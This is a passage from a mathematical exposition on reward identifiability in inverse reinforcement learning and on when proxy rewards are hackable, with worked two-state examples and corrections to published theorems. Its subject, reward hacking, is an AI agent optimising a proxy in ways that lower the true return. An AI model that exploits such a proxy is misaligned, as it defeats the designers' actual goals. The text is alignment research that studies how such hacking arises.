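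Suppose the two-state environment keeps its original transitions and the discount rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the true reward, the agent should go to state 1 and stay there, earning 2 per step. Under (2, 3, −3, 1), staying in state 0 earns 2 per step and staying in state 1 earns only 1. At a discount of 0.5, the penalty of 3 for moving from state 1 to state 0 outweighed this difference. At 0.9, later rewards count for enough that the difference outweighs the penalty. An agent that optimizes (2, 3, −3, 1) from state 1 therefore moves to state 0 and gets a true return of 9 instead of the 20 it would get by staying.

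Skalse and Abate prove that this danger applies to any data that all potential shaping leaves unchanged, such as the behaviour of a noisily optimal expert. Unless actions have no influence on the next state, a reward recovered from such data is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under any other discount, even one very close to the original.

### When rewards may depend on the next state

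So far the recovered reward could be wrong in only |S| − 1 directions. If rewards may depend on the next state, next-state redistribution adds many more. In Theorem 4.2 of their 2023 paper, Skalse and colleagues consider any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target number for each state-action pair. They show that the true reward can be redistributed without changing any policy's return in the old environment, so that its average in the new environment equals the target for every pair whose transitions changed.

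To prove this for one such pair, let x be the vector of rewards for the possible next states, and let p and q be the vectors of those states' old and new probabilities. We need p·x to equal the old average and q·x to equal the target. If p and q differ, they are linearly independent, because each sums to 1 and so neither can be a multiple of the other. Some x therefore satisfies both equations.

Suppose the move from state 0 to state 1 succeeds 75% of the time in the old environment and 70% of the time in the new one, and that its true reward is 0 whether it succeeds or fails. A reward of −500 for success and 1,500 for failure also averages 0 in the old environment, so the returns there can't distinguish it from the true reward. In the new environment it averages 0.7 × (−500) + 0.3 × 1,500 = 100. The smaller the change in the probabilities, the larger the rewards must be to produce a given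 average in the new environment. If the rewards had to lie between −3 and 3 and still average 0 in the old environment, their average in the new one could be at most 0.2.

Changing the transitions for a single state-action pair is enough to spoil the ranking of policies, because a huge positive or negative average reward for that pair outweighs everything else. Skalse and Abate show that whenever the transitions differ anywhere, each set of rewards that fit the old data contains rewards as far apart in the new environment as a STARC distance allows. The result covers anything computable from a Q-function, including the returns of all policies, optimal behaviour and noisily optimal behaviour.

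Assuming a reward of the form R(s,a) makes redistribution impossible, but the assumption holds only if the agent's reward does not depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that someone modeling a task can always add auxiliary states to the environment so that a simpler reward is enough, but someone collecting data may have no observations of those states.

### Returns from a second environment

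The transition probabilities determine which changes to the reward are invisible, meaning that they leave every policy's return the same. Returns from a second environment can therefore expose changes that are invisible in the first. The changes that remain undetectable are those in the intersection of the two environments' invisible subspaces.

In the original two-state environment, the invisible changes are the multiples of (−1, −3, 3, 1). When the passage is closed, both actions in state 0 lead to the same state, so shaping with Φ = (c, −c) adds −0.5c to the reward for each. The invisible changes are then the multiples of (−1, −1, 3, 1). Only the zero change is invisible in both environments, so their returns together determine the reward completely.

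One additional return, measured in the second environment, is enough to identify the reward. The returns in the first environment leave the candidates (1, 0, 0, 2) + t × (−1, −3, 3, 1). In the second environment, π11 uses (0,1) once and (1,1) once on average, so its return is −3t + 2 + t = 2 − 2t. If the measured return is 2, then t = 0 and the reward is (1, 0, 0, 2).

With ten states and four actions, the first environment leaves nine variables free, and a second environment with unrelated dynamics will usually provide the nine missing equations. But if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the returns cause large errors in the computed reward. If the passage in the second environment fails 1% of the time, the return of π11 changes by only about 0.01 for each unit of t. An error of 0.1 in that return then shifts t by about 10 and the computed R(0,1) by about 30. With the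 passage fully closed, the same error would shift R(0,1) by 0.15.

When rewards depend on the next state, at least |S| − 1 variables stay free however many environments we add, because transition-form shaping with a zero-average potential does not change any policy's return in any environment with the same discount and start distribution. This freedom is harmless as long as the discount stays the same. Determining everything else takes many environments. With ten states and four actions there are 400 unknowns, 9 of which this shaping leaves free. Each environment gives at most 31 independent equations, so finding the other 391 takes at least 13 environments.

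### Behaviour in several environments

Observing one noisily optimal expert in a single environment leaves |S| free variables, because any value function V is compatible with the expert's behaviour. Suppose we observe two such experts with the same reward and the same known temperature λ, in environments with different transitions or discounts. The formula for R in terms of an expert's policy and value function holds for both experts, with value functions V1 and V2. Setting the two expressions for R equal gives |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values of V1 and V2.

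The two-state example shows how this separates immediate rewards from future ones. Let λ = 1 and let the true reward be (1, 0, 0, 2). In the environment with the closed passage, both actions in state 0 lead to the same future, so the log-odds of action 0 against action 1 equal the difference in reward, which is 1, and the expert takes action 0 about 73% of the time. In the original environment, the log-odds are 0.43 and the expert takes action 0 about 61% of the time. The gap of 0.57 is γ times the extra value of being in state 1, so V1 is about 1.14 higher in state 1 than in state 0. This determines V1 up to a constant, and the formula then gives (1, 0, 0, 2) plus an unknown constant.

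Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ1 × (average of w under T1) = w̃(s) − γ2 × (average of w̃ under T2)

can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. They prove that the behaviour of two experts in such environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided that any reward fits both. Their definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T1ₐ and T2ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments and I the identity matrix. Write the blocks I − γ1T1ₐ and I − γ2T2ₐ side by side, and stack these rows for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when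 the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the two-state example the matrix has four rows, four columns and rank 3, so the test succeeds.

The rank can never be 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how an expert behaves in any environment. Cao and colleagues conclude that finding this constant requires observing rewards directly, or the value of at least one state. A single exact return also fixes the constant, so if two environments pass the rank test, the returns of all policies in both determine a state-action reward completely.

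The two experts may also share transitions and differ only in their discounts. Rolland and colleagues show that the test is simpler in this case. It uses the matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank |S| − 1, which means that only constant functions have the same average next value under all actions. The two-state environment satisfies this condition, since the agent can choose either state next.

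Rolland and colleagues ran the general test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The test also succeeded on a 100-cell grid where the agent doesn't always move as intended, both when the two experts faced different amounts of noise and when they differed only in their discount factors. In both cases the reward they computed matched the true one up to a constant.

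In practice the transition probabilities are estimated, and a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the test is reliable when this value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount. Cao and colleagues note that policies are estimated too, and that if the second smallest singular value is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the observed behaviour become large errors in the reward.

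### Variables the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains an exogenous variable, we cannot identify the reward up to a single constant, however many experts we observe, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. An exogenous variable is a part of the state that changes on its own, such as the weather or a stock market index. It may affect everything else, but neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affects it.

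Suppose we add 1 to every reward on sunny days and subtract 1 on rainy days. The agent can't affect the weather, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the agent's behaviour stays the same. Each value of something the agent can't affect can have its own bonus, so at least one free variable remains per value. A less obvious example in the ring of ten rooms is whether the room number is even or odd.

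This negative result is about behaviour, and knowing the exact returns can partly avoid it. If each day is sunny with probability 0.5, the bonus and the penalty cancel on average. In a second place, where each day is sunny with probability 0.8, they raise every return by (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2 at a discount of 0.5. The change would appear in the returns there, even though an expert would act exactly as before. With k kinds of weather, exact returns can determine all k bonuses if there are k places whose discounted weather totals are linearly independent. Additional places don't help if the weather follows the same pattern everywhere.

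### Transfer without full identification

We can plan well in a particular new environment without knowing the whole reward, as long as every reward that fits the old data leads to the right behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when observing an additional expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward, and they give a rank test for it. The condition is severe with only one old environment, because the changes to the reward that preserve behaviour form a space of |S| dimensions in each environment, and the two spaces would have to be the same.

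The condition is easier to meet with several old environments. Rolland and colleagues added wind to a grid, which gave 400 states, each combining a position and a wind direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward was never identifiable. Observing experts under different wind distributions still narrowed it down, but experts beyond the fourth added nothing. A reward that fitted the four experts differed visibly from the true one, but training on it under a new wind distribution produced the optimal policy.

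Two experts with different discounts can also be enough to predict behaviour under any third discount in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where the transition matrix of one action commutes with those of all other actions, so taking that action before or after another gives the same distribution over final states. For example, in an open grid, going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. They also give an environment with three states and two actions where the matrices do not commute and the prediction fails.

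The last example comes from corporate finance. A firm decides how much to invest, and its profits depend on its capital and on productivity shocks that it can't control. The model has 400 states, and the two experts faced shocks of different sizes. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. This left 248 free variables, compared with 400 with one expert. Even so, every reward that fitted both experts predicted the right behaviour in a third environment with much larger shocks.

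Rolland and colleagues removed the remaining ambiguity by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. The behaviour of the two experts then determined all three weights exactly. Even adding a constant to the reward was ruled out, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state and for every action.

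## What the count proves about proxy rewards

Skalse and colleagues needed the dimension of the visit counts for a theorem about proxy rewards. A designer who uses a proxy wants a guarantee that switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. According to the theorem, if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, the only proxies with this guarantee are those that rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give them all the same return.

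### Hackable rewards and simplifications

Two rewards R1 and R2, with returns J1 and J2, are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if they rank no two policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement. The rewards are equivalent on the set if they order its policies identically, ties included. A reward is trivial on the set if all the policies in it have the same return. Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any other, so the interesting question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

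R2 is a simplification of R1 if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no strict preference. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns the sum of their values. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 4, and the proxy leaves out the attic. The eight combinations have true values from 0 to 7 and, in the same order, proxy values of 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the proxy is a simplification. If the attic were worth 3, the same omission would make the proxy hackable, because the proxy would rank cleaning the bedroom above cleaning the attic even though the attic would be worth more.

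Even the harmless version fails once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.6 and otherwise doing nothing has an expected value of 2.4 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom is worth 3 under the true reward but 2 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

The same thing happens in the two-state environment. Let the true reward be (1, 0, 0, 2) and the proxy (1, 0.5, 0, 2), which adds a small bonus for moving from state 0 to state 1.

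| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| π01 | 3 | 3 |
| π10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| π11 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Like π11, but leaves state 1 with probability 0.04 | 2.82 | 3.09 |

The two rewards are unhackable on the four deterministic policies, and the true reward is a simplification of the proxy because it gives π01 and π11 the same return. The policy in the last row has a higher proxy return than π01 but a lower true return, so adding it to the set makes the rewards hackable.

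### Why the dimensions have to match

A policy's return depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, but it is linear in the visit counts. Skalse and colleagues therefore wanted to compare policies by taking small steps among the visit counts. This works only if each small step from one policy's counts leads to the counts of another policy in the set.

A set of policies is open if it contains every point close enough to each of its policies in the space of action probabilities. A policy that never takes some action can't belong to an open set, because some nearby points give that action a negative probability. Every policy in an open set therefore takes every action with positive probability and visits every state. Dividing its visit counts by the state totals then recovers the policy, as before, so no two policies in the set have the same counts. The map F from policies to visit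 counts is also continuous, so similar policies have similar counts.

The proof then applies a theorem from topology called invariance of domain. If a continuous map sends an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space, and no two points go to the same place, then the image is also open and the inverse map is continuous. The map can therefore stretch and bend the region but cannot flatten it into fewer dimensions.

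The theorem requires the two spaces to have the same dimension. A smooth line drawn on a sheet of paper without crossing itself shows why. The map from the line to the paper is continuous and one-to-one, but its image has no area. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free action probabilities, while a vector of visit counts has |S||A| entries. In the full space of those entries, the image of an open set of policies would be a lower-dimensional surface, and a small step could leave it. Proposition 2 shows that all the counts lie in an affine subspace with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where the theorem applies.

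In the two-state environment, the policies form a square, with one action probability along each axis, and F maps this square onto the quadrilateral of visit counts. If we shift both probabilities evenly from π00 to π11, the policies follow the square's diagonal through the uniform policy at its centre, but their counts follow a curve. If x is the count of moves from state 0 to state 1 and y is the count of moves back, the uniform policy has counts (0.5, 0.5), whereas the midpoint between the counts of π00 and π11 is (0.25, 0.25).

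The topology is convenient but not necessary. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the division that recovers a policy from its counts is smooth wherever all counts are positive. Counts close enough to those of π therefore give a policy that is still in the open set.

### Two rewards that pull in different directions

In the two-state environment, each return has the form constant + ax + by. The arrow (a, b), which points in the direction the return rises fastest, is (0, −3) for the true reward and (0.5, −3) for the proxy. In larger environments, the arrow is the reward minus potential shaping, the part of the reward that is orthogonal to every possible change in the visit counts.

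If the two arrows point in different directions, at an angle θ, we can scale both to length 1 and subtract the true reward's arrow from the proxy's. A step along the resulting vector raises the scaled proxy return and lowers the scaled true return, both in proportion to 1 − cos θ, which is positive even if the arrows point in opposite directions. In an open set, a short enough step leads from any policy to another policy in the set, so the two rewards are hackable.

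In the only remaining case, both arrows point the same way. Then J2 = cJ1 + d for some positive c, and the rewards order all policies identically. This gives Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper: if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set are also equivalent on it. Skalse and colleagues prove it using the planes on which each return is constant, but the reasoning is much the same.

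Together with the earlier counts, the theorem shows that a designer has little freedom in choosing an unhackable proxy. With ten states and four actions, rewards form a 40-dimensional space. The proxies that rank all policies the same way as a given non-trivial reward fill only 11 of those dimensions, and the trivial proxies fill 10. Every other proxy is hackable, so a random error in the reward, however small, will almost certainly produce a hackable proxy.

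A shorter argument works for the set of all policies. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best under both, since otherwise the rewards would rank their respective best policies in opposite orders. Likewise, some policy is worst under both. Consider an agent that tosses a biased coin once at the start, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. For any policy π, one value of λ, α, gives the agent the same J1 as π, and one value, β, gives it the same J2. If α were smaller than β, any λ between them would give a higher J1 than π but a lower J2, which contradicts unhackability. The same contradiction arises if α is larger, so α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards order all policies identically.

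Skalse and colleagues use this argument only for policies with memory. But some memoryless policy always has the same visit counts as the single-toss mixture, so the argument also covers the set of all memoryless policies. Theorem 1 is still needed for smaller sets, which may not contain a policy with those visit counts.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a third proof of the theorem, which doesn't use the return's linearity in the reward. A return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a gradient at every policy in an open set. Either some small change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, or the two gradients point in the same direction everywhere, which forces the same ranking. This proof also works when the agent has the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. If two sets of transition probabilities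 rank policies differently and neither makes all returns equal, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 applies even if a designer only cares about mistakes in ranking policies that a competent agent might use. Skalse and colleagues consider the policies whose return is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. However small ε is, this set contains an open set, because it includes all policies close enough to an optimal one, including those that occasionally try every action.

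Theorem 1 also covers policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, for some δ below 1, such as an agent that is 99% deterministic. The theorem applies because this set of policies contains an open set, which can be found by making a deterministic policy choose at random a small fraction of the time. The printed proof asks for a fraction above δ, but it should be below 1 − δ.

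These corollaries don't limit how much the true return can fall between the two policies in a hacking pair. In the two-state example, the best proxy return is 3.25. If two policies are both within ε of it, switching to the one with the higher proxy return can lower the true return by at most about 1.09ε, or about 0.11 for ε = 0.1.

This kind of loss can be small even when the proxy is bad. Suppose the proxy is (−1, 0, 0, −2), the exact negative of the true reward. Its best policy is π10, which has a true return of 0, the lowest possible. All policies within 0.1 of the best proxy return have true returns between 0 and 0.1, so switching among them never lowers the true return by more than 0.1. The real damage is the difference in true return between these policies and those the restriction excludes.

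### Finite sets of policies

With only finitely many policies, a small step in the visit counts usually leads outside the set, and unhackable pairs become possible. In the two-state environment, two deterministic policies have the same return when the reward function's arrow is at a right angle to the difference between their visit counts. The four deterministic policies form six pairs, so these ties give six lines through the origin, which divide the arrow's possible directions into 12 sectors. All rewards in one sector rank the four policies in the same strict order, so a reward function can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings.

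On the border between two sectors, exactly one pair of policies ties, and the rewards there are simplifications of the rewards on both sides. For example, if we turn the proxy's arrow from (0.5, −3) to (0, −3), we reach the border where π01 and π11 tie. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that in every strict ranking, exactly two of the six pairs can tie without making the reward trivial. This matches the two borders of each sector.

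Theorem 2, as printed, generalises this to any finite set that contains at least two policies with different visit counts. For any reward R1, there is supposed to be a non-trivial reward R2 that is unhackable with respect to R1 but not equivalent to it. The proof follows a continuous path from R1 to −R1, which reverses every strict preference. R2 is the reward at the first point where a strict preference becomes a tie, before any has reversed. The path must avoid trivial rewards, which make all the policies tie.

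The theorem fails if the set contains exactly two policies and R1 gives them different returns. A non-trivial R2 must also give them different returns. If R2 ranks them as R1 does, the two rewards are equivalent. Otherwise, they are hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies this gap and closes it by requiring that the visit counts of the policies do not all lie on one line.

The gap arises because the proof counts vectors when it should count differences between vectors. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same return, which need not be zero. If d of the visit-count vectors are linearly independent, setting all returns equal gives only d − 1 independent equations. The trivial rewards therefore fill |S||A| − (d − 1) dimensions, one more than the proof allows. For d = 2 they form a hyperplane with R1 on one side and −R1 on the other, so every path from R1 to −R1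 must cross it. For d = 3 a path can go around the trivial rewards, just as a path in ordinary space can go around a line.

More policies don't help if their counts lie on one line. In the two-state environment, a hundred policies could all stay in state 1 once there and differ only in how often they move there from state 0. Every reward would then rank them by that frequency, in increasing or decreasing order, or give them all the same return.

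The condition is mild, since the deterministic policies always satisfy it if there are at least two states. But the rewards that Theorem 2 guarantees may have little practical use, because the proof may change R1 only until the first two policies tie. The proof gives no way to find a proxy much simpler than the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can be either hackable or unhackable on an infinite policy set that contains no open set. In the two-state environment, one such set consists of π10 and all the policies that never leave state 1. On this set, the true reward is a simplification of the proxy with the bonus. If we add all the policies that always leave state 0, the set still has no area in the quadrilateral, but it now contains the policy from the last row of the table, and the two rewards are hackable.

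### When a simplification exists

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. The test groups policies with equal returns. Within each group, it subtracts one policy's visit counts from those of each other policy. Let z be the number of linearly independent vectors among the differences from all the groups, and D the number among the visit counts themselves. According to the printed theorem, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when z ≤ D − 2.

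*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not discuss this theorem, and the conference and preprint versions of the 2022 paper give the same condition. A calculation in the two-state environment shows that the condition needs the same correction as Theorem 2. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) from the first example ties only π00 and π01, so z = 1. Three of the visit-count vectors are linearly independent, so D = 3. The condition 1 ≤ 3 − 2 holds, so by the theorem a non-trivial simplification should exist.

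No such reward exists. The return under the original reward is 1 + 4x, so its arrow is (4, 0). Another reward keeps the tie between π00 and π01 only if its arrow lies on the same line. If that arrow points the same way, the new reward is equivalent to the original. If it points the opposite way, the new reward reverses the other preferences. If the arrow is zero, the new reward is trivial.

The proof wrongly assumes that a reward is trivial only if its vector is zero. The reward (1, 1, 1, 1) is also trivial, because it gives every policy a return of 2. Apart from invisible shaping, the rewards that tie π00 with π01 are the combinations of (0, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which form a plane. The trivial rewards form a line in this plane that separates (0, 3, 2, 1) from its negative, so the path in the proof has to cross it.

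The remedy is to count the independent differences between the policies' visit counts. There are D − 1 of these differences, so the condition becomes z ≤ D − 3.

| Deterministic policies in the two-state environment | z | Printed condition | Corrected condition | Non-trivial simplification exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0 | 0 ≤ 1, holds | 0 ≤ 0, holds | Yes |
| One tie | 1 | 1 ≤ 1, holds | 1 ≤ 0, fails | No |

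No non-trivial reward in this environment has more than one tie, so under the printed condition every non-trivial reward would have a non-trivial simplification. Yet Skalse and colleagues introduced this environment to show that some rewards have none. Their computed list of rankings is correct and agrees with the corrected condition. A corollary of Theorem 3 needs a similar correction. The corollary is stated for two or more policies whose returns all differ, and it guarantees a non-trivial simplification, but with exactly two policies the only possible tie makes the reward trivial.

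None of this affects Theorem 1, whose proof uses the dimension of the affine subspace and so already counts differences.

### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It makes two rewards hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either policy. For example, the proxy (1, 0.5, 0, 2) is hackable with respect to the true reward (1, 0, 0, 2) on the set of all policies. But the proxy's only optimal policy, π11, is also optimal under the true reward, so an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly loses nothing.

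They trace the main problem to symmetry. A policy with a high true return and a low proxy return makes a pair hackable, just as a policy with a low true return and a high proxy return does, although an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. In their example, an agent won't solve climate change while it is learning to wash dishes. They make an exception for simple behaviours of this kind, which an agent may find early in training. The designer could then trust the proxy before the true return falls as training continues.

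The conclusions for AI systems depend on how much weight one gives to the strict definition. If a reward for a narrow task serves as a proxy for everything people value, the two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and not safe to optimise. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking that policy before deployment. They also caution that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their results cover only finite environments and rewards that don't depend on history.

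One suggested relaxation is to ignore misorderings that lower the true return by at most ε. In the two-state example, switching policies to raise the proxy return can lower the true return by up to about 0.41. The worst case starts from π00, which has a return of only 1.5 under both rewards, so a well-trained agent would not be using that policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar relaxation for errors in the transition probabilities, counting a pair of policies only if their returns differ by more than ε under both models. The same idea gives a bound for rewards. If no entry of the proxy is off by more than b, no return is off by more than b/(1 − γ). If two policies were in opposite orders under the true reward and the proxy, with a gap of more than ε under each, the two gaps would add up to more than 2ε. The errors in the two returns can account for at most 2b/(1 −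 γ), so no such pair exists when b/(1 − γ) ≤ ε.

Errors in the transitions accumulate faster than errors in the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that no pair counts if 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this holds for any discount γ below 0.9. The tolerance ε needed for a given δ grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the tolerance needed for a given reward error grows linearly.

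Another suggestion from the 2022 paper is to count how many pairs of policies the proxy misorders, which requires assuming which policies the agent will encounter. In the two-state example, the proxy misorders none of the six pairs of deterministic policies. If the agent instead compares a policy with a close neighbour, and all directions in the drawing of the quadrilateral are equally likely, the proxy misorders about 5% of the pairs, because the two arrows are 9.5 degrees apart.

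Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) compare the policy that optimises the proxy with a reference policy, instead of comparing all pairs of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that optimises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this standard, (1, 0.5, 0, 2) is not hackable from any reference policy, because the policy that optimises it, π11, has the highest possible true return.

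However, the correlation requirement makes the free variables matter again. Let the reference policy be uniform, so that it uses all four state-action pairs equally often. The reward (2, 3, −3, 1) gives every policy the same return as the true reward (1, 0, 0, 2), but the correlation between the two rewards is only about 0.23. With more shaping, (5, 12, −12, −2) also preserves every policy's return, but its correlation with the true reward is slightly negative. It would not qualify as a correlated proxy, although optimising it in this environment is safe.

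*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment by the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward on the state-action pairs that a policy visits. For π10 and the proxy (2, 3, −3, 1), this gap is 3 at every step, but the signed differences cancel in the return. Measures that first remove shaping, such as the STARC distances, avoid this problem.
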